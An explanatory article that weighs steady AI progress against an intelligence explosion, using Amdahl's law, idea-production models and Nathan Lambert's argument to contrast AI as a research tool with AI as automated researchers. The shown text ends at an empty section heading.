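# Steady AI progress or an intelligence explosion: AI as a research tool and AI as added researchers

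## What steady progress and an intelligence explosion mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better. The main alternative is steady progress, in which AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, which is already quick, and human researchers use AI systems as tools. Which outcome to expect has become a practical question because the companies that build the most capable systems now use them to help build the next ones.

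Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will serve as a research tool or as additional researchers. A research tool makes a limited number of people more productive, but those people must still do part of the work. An automated researcher could do the whole job, from choosing a question to interpreting the result, and each copy would add another researcher.

The argument for an explosion is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in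 the twentieth century (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*). No one did, but that does little to weaken his argument. A bigger gap is that the argument includes no estimate of how quickly each machine would design the next. If each took ten years to design a slightly better successor, Good's premises would all hold, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

The definition in use in 2026 includes a timescale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a sharp speed-up, caused by AI itself, in which improvements to AI that would otherwise take years arrive within months or sooner. Chan and Winter's colleagues on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper also starts from a less capable AI than Good did,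 one that has to be good at AI research but need not surpass everyone at everything.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developers train it with a very large calculation, called a training run, that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well on its training data and tasks. Before the run begins, researchers come up with ideas that might work better, such as a change to the network's design or a new way of generating practice problems. They test these ideas with experiment compute (computing power set aside for trying things out), often on smaller models, and use what works in the final training run, which can take three months or more.

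The final training run is the best-known part of developing a model, but it accounts for a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs of models it released. They put the share at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

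AI progress has two broad sources. One is more compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to a November estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The other is better algorithms and data, which let developers get the same capability from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and it has tripled if last year's result now takes a third of the training compute.

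Estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with four times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. AI could raise efficiency faster than compute, because better chips can't be used until factories and data centres are ready for them, while a better training method can go into use almost at once. For that reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software advances alone.

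### Three shapes of growth

"Steady" can describe quite different curves. Each quantity in the table starts at 1. The first grows by the same amount every year, and the second is multiplied by the same number every year. The third is multiplied by two, then three, then four, and so on.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
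| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

Feedback can produce these growth patterns. Let A be a measure of an AI system's capability. If A rises at a constant rate whatever its level, growth is linear. If the rate is proportional to A, as with money at compound interest, growth is exponential. If each doubling of A more than doubles the rate, growth is faster than exponential.

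Some curves of this last kind reach infinity by a definite date. For example, when the rate is proportional to A squared, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that reaching infinity this way is harder than economists' models suggest. If the rate is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. More importantly, real feedback comes in rounds, since somebody or something has to build the next system before it can help. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and A stays finite however large the gain in each. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The models are meant to fit a stretch of the curve before some limit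 slows growth.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without a feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's.

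### Why the verdict depends on the scale

The same growth can look exponential or linear depending on how we measure it. If we record the number of doublings so far instead of the quantity itself, the exponential column of the table reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is linear.

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating system that players use. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. Ord points out that one could equally say chess programs have improved exponentially, because their odds against a fixed opponent have multiplied year after year.

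The same thing happens with the best-known summary of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are poor for following long trends, since early models score near zero on them and later ones near full marks. The ECI stitches many together. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and finds the values that best fit this equation to all the known scores:

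expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* example, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the reasoning test ARC-AGI and about 35 on another benchmark, WeirdML. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates or compute, so if ECI scores form a straight line over time, it is not because the method assumed a trend.

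Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

The same AI models can show linear progress on Epoch's index and exponential progress on the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon grew about sevenfold annually.

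Effective compute, like the time horizon, grows exponentially when the capability index rises steadily. Ho and colleagues model capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b rises as algorithms improve. This makes capability proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, so equal steps on the index require multiplying effective compute by the same factor each time. With their average value for k, a year of recent progress, about 13 points on the published scale, corresponds to roughly a 26-fold increase. Better algorithms would account for a factor of about six, and more training compute for the remaining four or five. The estimate is loose, since the k values from the three model families they studied imply anything from 16-fold to nearly 100-fold, but any of these values requires exponential growth in the inputs. People who call this progress steady may therefore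 agree on every fact with people who call it exponential.

Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from 2026, disputes this. The size of an ECI interval depends on the S-shaped curve in the equation, and a differently shaped curve fits the data almost equally well, so the data show which models are better but not by how much. Time horizons aren't a literal measure of ability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, which would make one version update a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. The objection seems right about measurement in general, though it leaves the ranking of models mostly intact.

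The definition of an intelligence explosion partly avoids the problem of choosing a scale, because it measures progress in calendar time. Rescaling the vertical axis does not change the date on which a model first reached a given level. If models make progress in three months that would otherwise have taken three years, they do so on the ECI, on time horizons and on any other scale that ranks them in the same order. But someone still has to estimate when models would have reached that level without the acceleration, and if they do this by extending an old trend, the estimate depends on the scale.

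The index also has more ordinary limits. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are tidier than most paid work, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that uses images. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A rising ECI is good evidence that models are getting better at what benchmarks test, but weaker evidence about whether they can do a researcher's job.

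### Helping, speeding up and feeding back

Three claims about AI and AI research are often made together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The most modest claim is that AI helps with the research, which hardly anyone disputes. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company.

It is a further claim that AI progress as a whole goes faster as a result. Research needs compute as well as labour, so a gain in one person's output shrinks on its way to the final result. Todd takes an estimate that AI made researchers at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive in early 2026 and works out that overall progress would run only about 1.2 times as fast. The researchers' own figure was fourfold, and even that, by Anthropic's estimate, would less than double the pace. (Anthropic has since measured its speed-up in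 other ways.)

The strongest claim is that each better AI system makes the next improvement come sooner. This is the kind of recursive self-improvement that matters for an intelligence explosion, but a feedback loop alone does not guarantee it. Chip design has long had such a loop, since engineers design better chips with software that runs on existing ones. Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each round adds compared with how much harder the next round is, and the growth models in this debate are meant to capture this.

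AI could also speed up progress drastically without setting off further acceleration. Ord imagines AI making progress ten times as fast and then holding it at that rate. The curve would keep its shape, but a decade's worth of advances would arrive every year. This one-time acceleration would count as an intelligence explosion under the 2026 definition and would bring many of the same dangers. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord finds an explosion through recursive self-improvement credible but expects that it probably will not happen.

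People who expect roughly linear progress think AI will remain mostly a research tool and that friction will cancel much of what it adds, a process the researcher Nathan Lambert calls lossy self-improvement. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will become a workforce of automated researchers that improves its successors faster than the remaining problems get harder. Others accept that AI may eventually do all of the research but doubt that an explosion would follow, because experiments would still need compute and time, and good ideas would keep getting harder to find.

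## A tool for researchers or more researchers

Some observers take the growing use of AI at leading companies as a sign that fully automated research is coming. Others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop. A research tool and an automated researcher have very different limits, and simple arithmetic is enough to work them out.

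### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 hours. They spend 70 hours on execution (writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the data) and 30 on idea generation and judgement (choosing the question, forming a hypothesis and deciding what the results mean).

If the researcher gets a tool that makes execution ten times faster, the 70 hours shrink to 7. The thinking still takes 30 hours, so the project takes 37. In the time one project used to take, the researcher can finish 100/37, or about 2.7. Even with an infinitely fast tool, the project would take 30 hours, so the uplift can never exceed 100/30, or about 3.3.

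An AI that does all 100 hours has no such limit. If it works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes ten projects in the time a person takes to finish one. It also needs nobody's attention, so the company can start more copies on other projects for as long as it has chips to run them on.

A tool therefore multiplies the output of the researchers who use it, while automated researchers add to their number. With the tenfold tool, a company of 1,000 researchers has an effective research population of 2,700. Better tools could raise that to at most 3,333, and the company would have to hire to go further. With automated researchers, the effective research population is 1,000 plus however many automated researchers the company's compute can support.

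That second number could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a single word). On a set of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI of expert standard would need about as much compute to run as today's models, but it may need far more at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study of full automation by the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of that AI would do the work of only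 a few thousand people.

### Amdahl's law and its assumptions

Computer scientists know the ceiling of 3.3 as an instance of Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. The formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and N is how many times faster it gets. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For the project above, p is 0.7 and the limit is 1/0.3.

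*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents do the routine subtasks, and the person does those new enough to need human judgement. More agents do not help with the person's share, because nobody can divide up one person's thinking.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the part that speeds up and the part that does not. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that this assumption no longer fits modern computers. It fits research only roughly, because people choose projects with more execution when execution gets faster. Suppose the researcher still spends 30 hours thinking but now lets the tenfold tool run for the other 70. The tool does 700 hours' worth of execution, so the project contains 730 hours' worth of work instead of 100. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. The uplift is then 7.3, but only if ten times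 as many experiments on the same idea are worth ten times as much, which they rarely are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats the extra output as more routine work, with no more exploration than before.

The human share of the work can also grow, because explaining the task to the AI and checking its output take time that the formula doesn't count. If checking takes five hours, the project takes 42 hours and the uplift falls from 2.7 to 2.4. With an infinitely fast tool, the uplift would be 2.9 instead of 3.3. So 3.3 is a good guide to how a fixed human share limits a tool, but the uplift in real projects could be higher or lower.

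### From one project to the pace of progress

Amdahl's law describes a single project. To find out whether progress speeds up over time, economists use an equation called an idea production function, which goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With a constant θ to set the units, it reads

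dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

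There is evidence for both effects outside AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier estimates) that found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas. Another meta-analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

Suppose first that the number of researchers stays fixed. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, θ · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 32% longer than the one before.

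A research tool raises the effective value of L without changing this pattern. The best possible tool in the 100-hour example multiplies L by 3.3. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, progress becomes about twice as fast on the day the tool arrives. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find and the tool can't raise effective L any further, so growth slows, returning to its original rate once efficiency has risen sixfold. At the recent pace of three- to fourfold a year, a sixfold gain takes less than two years.

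Human researchers can keep growth steady only if their number keeps growing. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) stays constant when λ times the growth rate of the research workforce (L) equals β times the growth rate of A. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past growth in efficiency and research effort, before anyone has built an automated researcher.

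### When the researchers are software

Forethought uses a toy example to explain what full automation changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

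But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers instead of six. Two AI researchers write them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling comes sooner than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

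The equation gives the same result. With fully automated research and fixed compute, the number of researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, so L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the values are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table shows how these changes compound over ten doublings, which increase A about a thousandfold, assuming the first doubling takes six months in every case.

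| Values | Who does the research | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | A fixed number of people | 6 years | 23 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Automated researchers | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | A fixed number of people | 21 years | 61 years |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | Automated researchers | 21 months | 10 years |

Full automation saves decades in both cases, but progress accelerates in only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise point out that automatable research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. In their terms, research is automatable when AI can make advances as well as people can at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when better AI is enough to speed up progress without more people or more compute.

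The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is. Forethought's calculations leave out the loss from parallel work, which is the same as setting λ to 1. With an r of 1.5, each doubling then takes 21% less time than the one before, instead of 13%. Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, Forethought finds that AI software would still improve about 30-fold within a year before slowing down. Automation may also increase the workforce from thousands to millions, which would speed up progress whatever r is.

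The weakest step in the derivation is L = kA. It is justified if a rise in A means that each copy needs less compute to run, since the same chips can then run proportionally more copies. But A usually measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard, and gains of that kind give a company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and call the assumption potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. Many mediocre researchers may never equal one brilliant one, in which case a gain in quality is worth more than L = kA implies.

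### How economists have modelled the two roles

Most economists who write about AI and research have modelled AI as a tool. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) do so explicitly in *AI in Science*, where AI helps scientists search through large numbers of possible combinations but does not replace them.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, ask whether AI could set off a growth explosion, which they define as world output growing by at least 30% a year. One of their models treats AI as a research-augmenting technology. It has two stocks of knowledge, AI and everything else, and human researchers work on each. Advances in AI make researchers in other fields more productive, and advances in those fields make AI researchers more productive.

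They set λ at 0.8. For the difficulty of finding ideas, they use US estimates of 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for AI, the latter borrowed from the semiconductor industry. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general knowledge eventually grows by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, both stocks shrink at the same rates. With these values, the size of the human population determines the long-run result, however useful the AI is.

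In another model, Almeida and colleagues treat AI as a "researcher scale enhancing technology". Despite the name, all the researchers in this model are human, and AI helps them rule out dead ends, which raises λ. Growth explodes if the number of researchers rises and collapses if it falls. In a third model, AI helps people use past knowledge. In some of the simulations, AI knowledge surges for about a decade and then slows. Almeida and colleagues conclude that a lasting explosion would need an unusual combination of parameter values and is not imminent.

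This result is about AI as a tool, since people stay in the research process in all three models and none includes an automated researcher. Almeida and colleagues do discuss AI replacing all human labour, which would let an economy accumulate workers as it accumulates machines. Their equation then gives explosive growth, but they set this case aside because, in January 2024, they regarded such an AI as science fiction. They therefore agree with people who expect an intelligence explosion that full automation would cause explosive growth, but disagree about whether it is worth planning for.

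In their research-augmenting model, better AI also speeds up AI research only indirectly, by first raising general knowledge, which grows slowly. With their numbers, a 10% gain in AI leads to a further gain of about 5%, then 2.7%, and so on until the effect dies out. If AI worked on AI directly, the same borrowed values would give an r of 0.8/0.4, or 2. The 0.4 comes from semiconductors, so this isn't evidence about the real r, but it shows how much of their conclusion depends on leaving out the direct route.

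Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks and asks how much progress a fixed budget can buy. This depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, meaning how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. His main example uses bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law. Estimates for hundreds of fields show that bottlenecks in the typical field are close to that strength, but these estimates are based on differences between human collaborators, not on machines.

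Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the third of the budget no longer spent on machines can pay for more people on the remaining tasks, which speeds those up by another factor of 1.5. A laboratory with the 70/30 split of the 100-hour project could reach a speed-up of about 11 instead of 3.3, as long as extra people speed up thinking as readily as they speed up other work. That is doubtful for a single project, where one person often has to understand the whole problem.

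In Jones's model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Even if AI does its tasks infinitely well, it has to take over about half of the tasks people now do to make progress ten times as fast. If it takes over 60%, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed; at 80%, 10 times is enough. Jones notes that computers already far outperform people at some tasks. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

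The model also implies that automation alone may not transform research. If machines are only just worth using in place of people, giving them all the remaining tasks adds nothing to progress, because an automated researcher that costs as much as a human one is no better than another hire. The case for a huge AI workforce therefore depends on the copies being cheap as well as autonomous.

Jones holds the research budget fixed and assumes that progress in AI does not improve the machines, so the results give the size of a one-time jump but don't show whether an explosion would follow. The results also vary by field. Jones accepts that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, while drug development would still have to wait for experiments. AI research is mostly software, but it also needs large experiments, so it lies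 somewhere between the two.

### A difference of kind or of degree

So far the two roles look different in kind. If people must do any fixed share of the work, there is a finite ceiling, and growth eventually slows beneath it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) also uses calculation as its example. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such human tasks "weak links" and argues that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

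When AI does the vast majority of the work, people still do some of it, but their share need not stay at 30%. If it falls to 3%, the ceiling on the speedup rises to 33 times, and at 0.3% it rises to 333 times. The table uses Amdahl's formula to show how much more a researcher would get done if AI did its share of the work 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast as a person.

| Work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
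|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3% | 7.9 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.3% | 9.7 | 77 | 250 | 333 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, it hardly matters whether people do 0.3% of the work or none of it. Output is 9.7 times what people would produce alone in the first case and 10 times in the second, so an outside observer could not tell the tool from the automated researcher. If AI works a thousand times as fast, leaving people that 0.3% reduces output by three-quarters. The importance of autonomy therefore depends on how fast and plentiful the AI is.

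A tool that leaves people very little to do could also cause an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. With λ at 0.6, a 33-fold rise in research output makes progress about eight times as fast, and a 333-fold rise makes it about 33 times as fast, so that three years of advances would take about a month. Progress would then slow as new ideas got harder to find, but with β at 0.4 it would not return to its old pace until algorithmic efficiency had risen about 6,000-fold.

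Even the feedback loop can run for a while when people still do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, and full automation is only one way to make that response strong. In the 100-hour project, a faster AI shortens only the AI's part. Making the AI 1% faster raises output by about 0.9% if that part takes up 90% of the time, but by only about 0.2% if it takes up 20%. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI's speed, progress accelerates as long as the AI's part takes up more than 1/r of the project's time, which is two-thirds when r is 1.5. With 3% of the work left to people, acceleration would stop once the AI was about 16 times as fast as a person. With 0.3% left, it would stop at about 166 times.

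The human share could also keep shrinking as AI improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a case where AI never takes over every task, and finds that an explosion can still happen if the human share and the cost of AI labour both fall quickly enough. Economic history offers some support for the view that automation is gradual. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that within the tasks they study, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. On their account, the gains from automation have come mainly from moving more and more tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Automating AI research would continue that process.

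But the human share may not shrink smoothly towards zero. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a discussion that Benjamin Jones cites, argues that new tools can create new work for people. Almeida and colleagues describe a study of bioscience laboratories where AI gave researchers more checking, data preparation and robot supervision to do. The last few tasks may also be the hardest to hand over to AI. If so, a fall in the human share from 30% to 3% would be little help in predicting when it will reach zero.

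The small share of work left to people matters a great deal once the AI workforce is large. Suppose a company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers but people still had to do 0.3% of the work. It would need 60,000 human researchers to keep all that AI busy, and frontier companies employ thousands. The difference between AI as a tool and AI as added researchers is one of degree when a company has a modest amount of AI labour, but it becomes one of kind at the scale described in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

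### Why AI has to do both the ideas and the execution

Execution takes 70 hours of the 100-hour project, and idea generation and judgement take the other 30. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did all of the execution would raise output at most 3.3 times, because people would still need 30 hours to do the thinking. An AI that did only the thinking would raise output at most 1.4 times, since people would still need 70 hours to carry out each project. An AI that is ten times as fast at both parts raises output tenfold, and making it even faster would raise output further.

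The ceiling stays because neither kind of work can replace the other, and copying the AI adds only to the kind it can already do. A thousand coding agents soon run out of things to do if one person has to think of every experiment. Likewise, an AI that produces promising hypotheses by the thousand is little use if people have to write the code to test each one.

Research is also iterative, because the result of one experiment helps determine the next. If a person takes a day to read the results and choose the next experiment, the project completes one round a day, even if the AI finishes each experiment in a minute. The AI could run many experiments at once, but it would have to choose them all before seeing any results.

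Helping with ideas does not remove the limit either. If an AI suggests hypotheses and a researcher picks the best, so that the thinking takes 15 hours instead of 30, the limit rises to 6.7. A system can even carry out every visible stage of a project and remain a tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generated ideas, wrote code, ran experiments, analysed the results and drafted papers, all within research environments that people had supplied. As long as people have to build each environment, the number of projects depends on how many environments they can build.

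When AI can do both parts, including choosing what to work on, the number of people no longer limits how much research gets done. Compute and time still do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a large AI workforce is useful only to the extent that a person or system can divide up its work and combine the results.

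## The case for roughly linear progress

People who expect steady progress can still think AI is a very powerful research tool. Nathan Lambert, who specialises in post-training (the stages after a model's main training run that turn it into a useful assistant), is one example. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress and perhaps AI that could replace most remote workers, but expected the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

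According to Lambert, recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves and producing new models in a closed loop, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lost efficiency would turn exponential growth into an S-curve that levels off early. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors, but thinks these assumptions will fail because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research, agents working in parallel repeat each other, and people ration the compute.

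### Climbing known hills

AI agents already do well at research that aims to improve a single score. Lambert's example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents run their own experiments to reduce a model's test loss (its error on data it has not trained on). Each experiment has a clear result, so the agent can keep changes that help and discard the rest, which researchers call hill-climbing.

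A frontier model has to be good at many things, and a change that improves its coding may make its writing worse. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. The changes also affect one another. Ten optional changes give 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to try at full size, so researchers need a sense of which ones will work together. Lambert thinks this skill distinguishes the best researchers, and that practice at optimising a single metric doesn't teach it.

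A company could try to get round this by combining all its tests into one weighted score for agents to optimise, but someone would still have to choose the tests and weights. Lambert wrote of the people who build AI benchmarks, on Interconnects in October 2026, that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard".

Lambert made an earlier version of this argument in April 2025, in *State of play of AI progress*, replying to AI 2027. In that forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, coding agents mature into research agents and AI progress goes from twice its usual speed to a hundred times within a few years. Lambert objected that research could speed up that much only if inefficient use of compute and the difficulty of writing code were all that held it back. In practice, researchers also spend their time looking through data, building up intuitions and gambling on large training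 runs on a hunch.

One of Lambert's examples comes from Tülu 3, an open post-training project. The team found that a small synthetic dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and says nobody could have reached it by hill-climbing. That may be true, but a company that can run ten times as many experiments should also get more lucky finds, as long as a person or an AI system notices them.

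In the 2025 reply, Lambert also warned that companies pay for practice data almost identical to the questions in popular benchmarks, so scores can rise sharply without a matching rise in general ability. That warning is still reasonable, but Lambert's point that AI had read nearly everything and discovered nothing no longer holds, since AI has now proved major open conjectures in mathematics. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026; RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), Lambert treats mathematics as an exception and says current methods do not generalise nearly as well in fields where answers can only be partly checked.

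### Waiting for the next hill

Lambert expects AI to automate engineering first and then basic model research, such as choosing a network's design and settings. Lambert sees no simple next step after that. Further gains would need either thousands of agents working together well or a paradigm shift comparable to the arrival of reasoning models, and Lambert doubts that better hill-climbing leads to such a shift.

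Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, made a similar distinction on a podcast in September 2026. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he separated research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. The summary's example of open-ended science is GPT. DeepMind had been trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next token of text, and optimising game-playing programs would not have led to that idea, however long it continued.

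Suppose people find a new paradigm every two years, and companies normally need those two years to get most of the gains from it. If AI cuts that to six months, progress is four times as fast for six months and then stalls for 18, so the average pace doesn't change. In *Thoughts on The Curve*, written after a conference in October 2025, Lambert described a similar pattern, in which progress keeps a consistent pace in the long run but feels like big jumps and periods of stagnation.

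The example works only if AI doesn't help people find the next paradigm. It also assumes that each paradigm has fairly little room for improvement. Getting two years of gains in six months already comes close to an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, and the burst would last longer if a paradigm had more room for improvement.

### Too many agents, too little compute

Lambert argues that adding more parallel agents brings diminishing returns. Three or four coding agents help a researcher enormously, and some people can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks for them every day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions, so each extra copy adds less. Lambert uses Amdahl's law to illustrate the resulting limit, which comes from the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

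People also decide who gets compute. Lambert says the early improvements made with AI used less than $1 million of compute a day, and doubts that a company would let AI run research projects costing billions without people in charge. Lambert concedes that this friction is not substantial, though it is relevant to fears of losing control of AI.

In 2025 Lambert suggested a way to check the broader claim. If extra research compute produced very rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of compute for research would suggest that no such feedback exists. This evidence would be weak, since a company may need today's revenue to pay for next year's chips even if the feedback is strong.

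### Exponential effort and linear results

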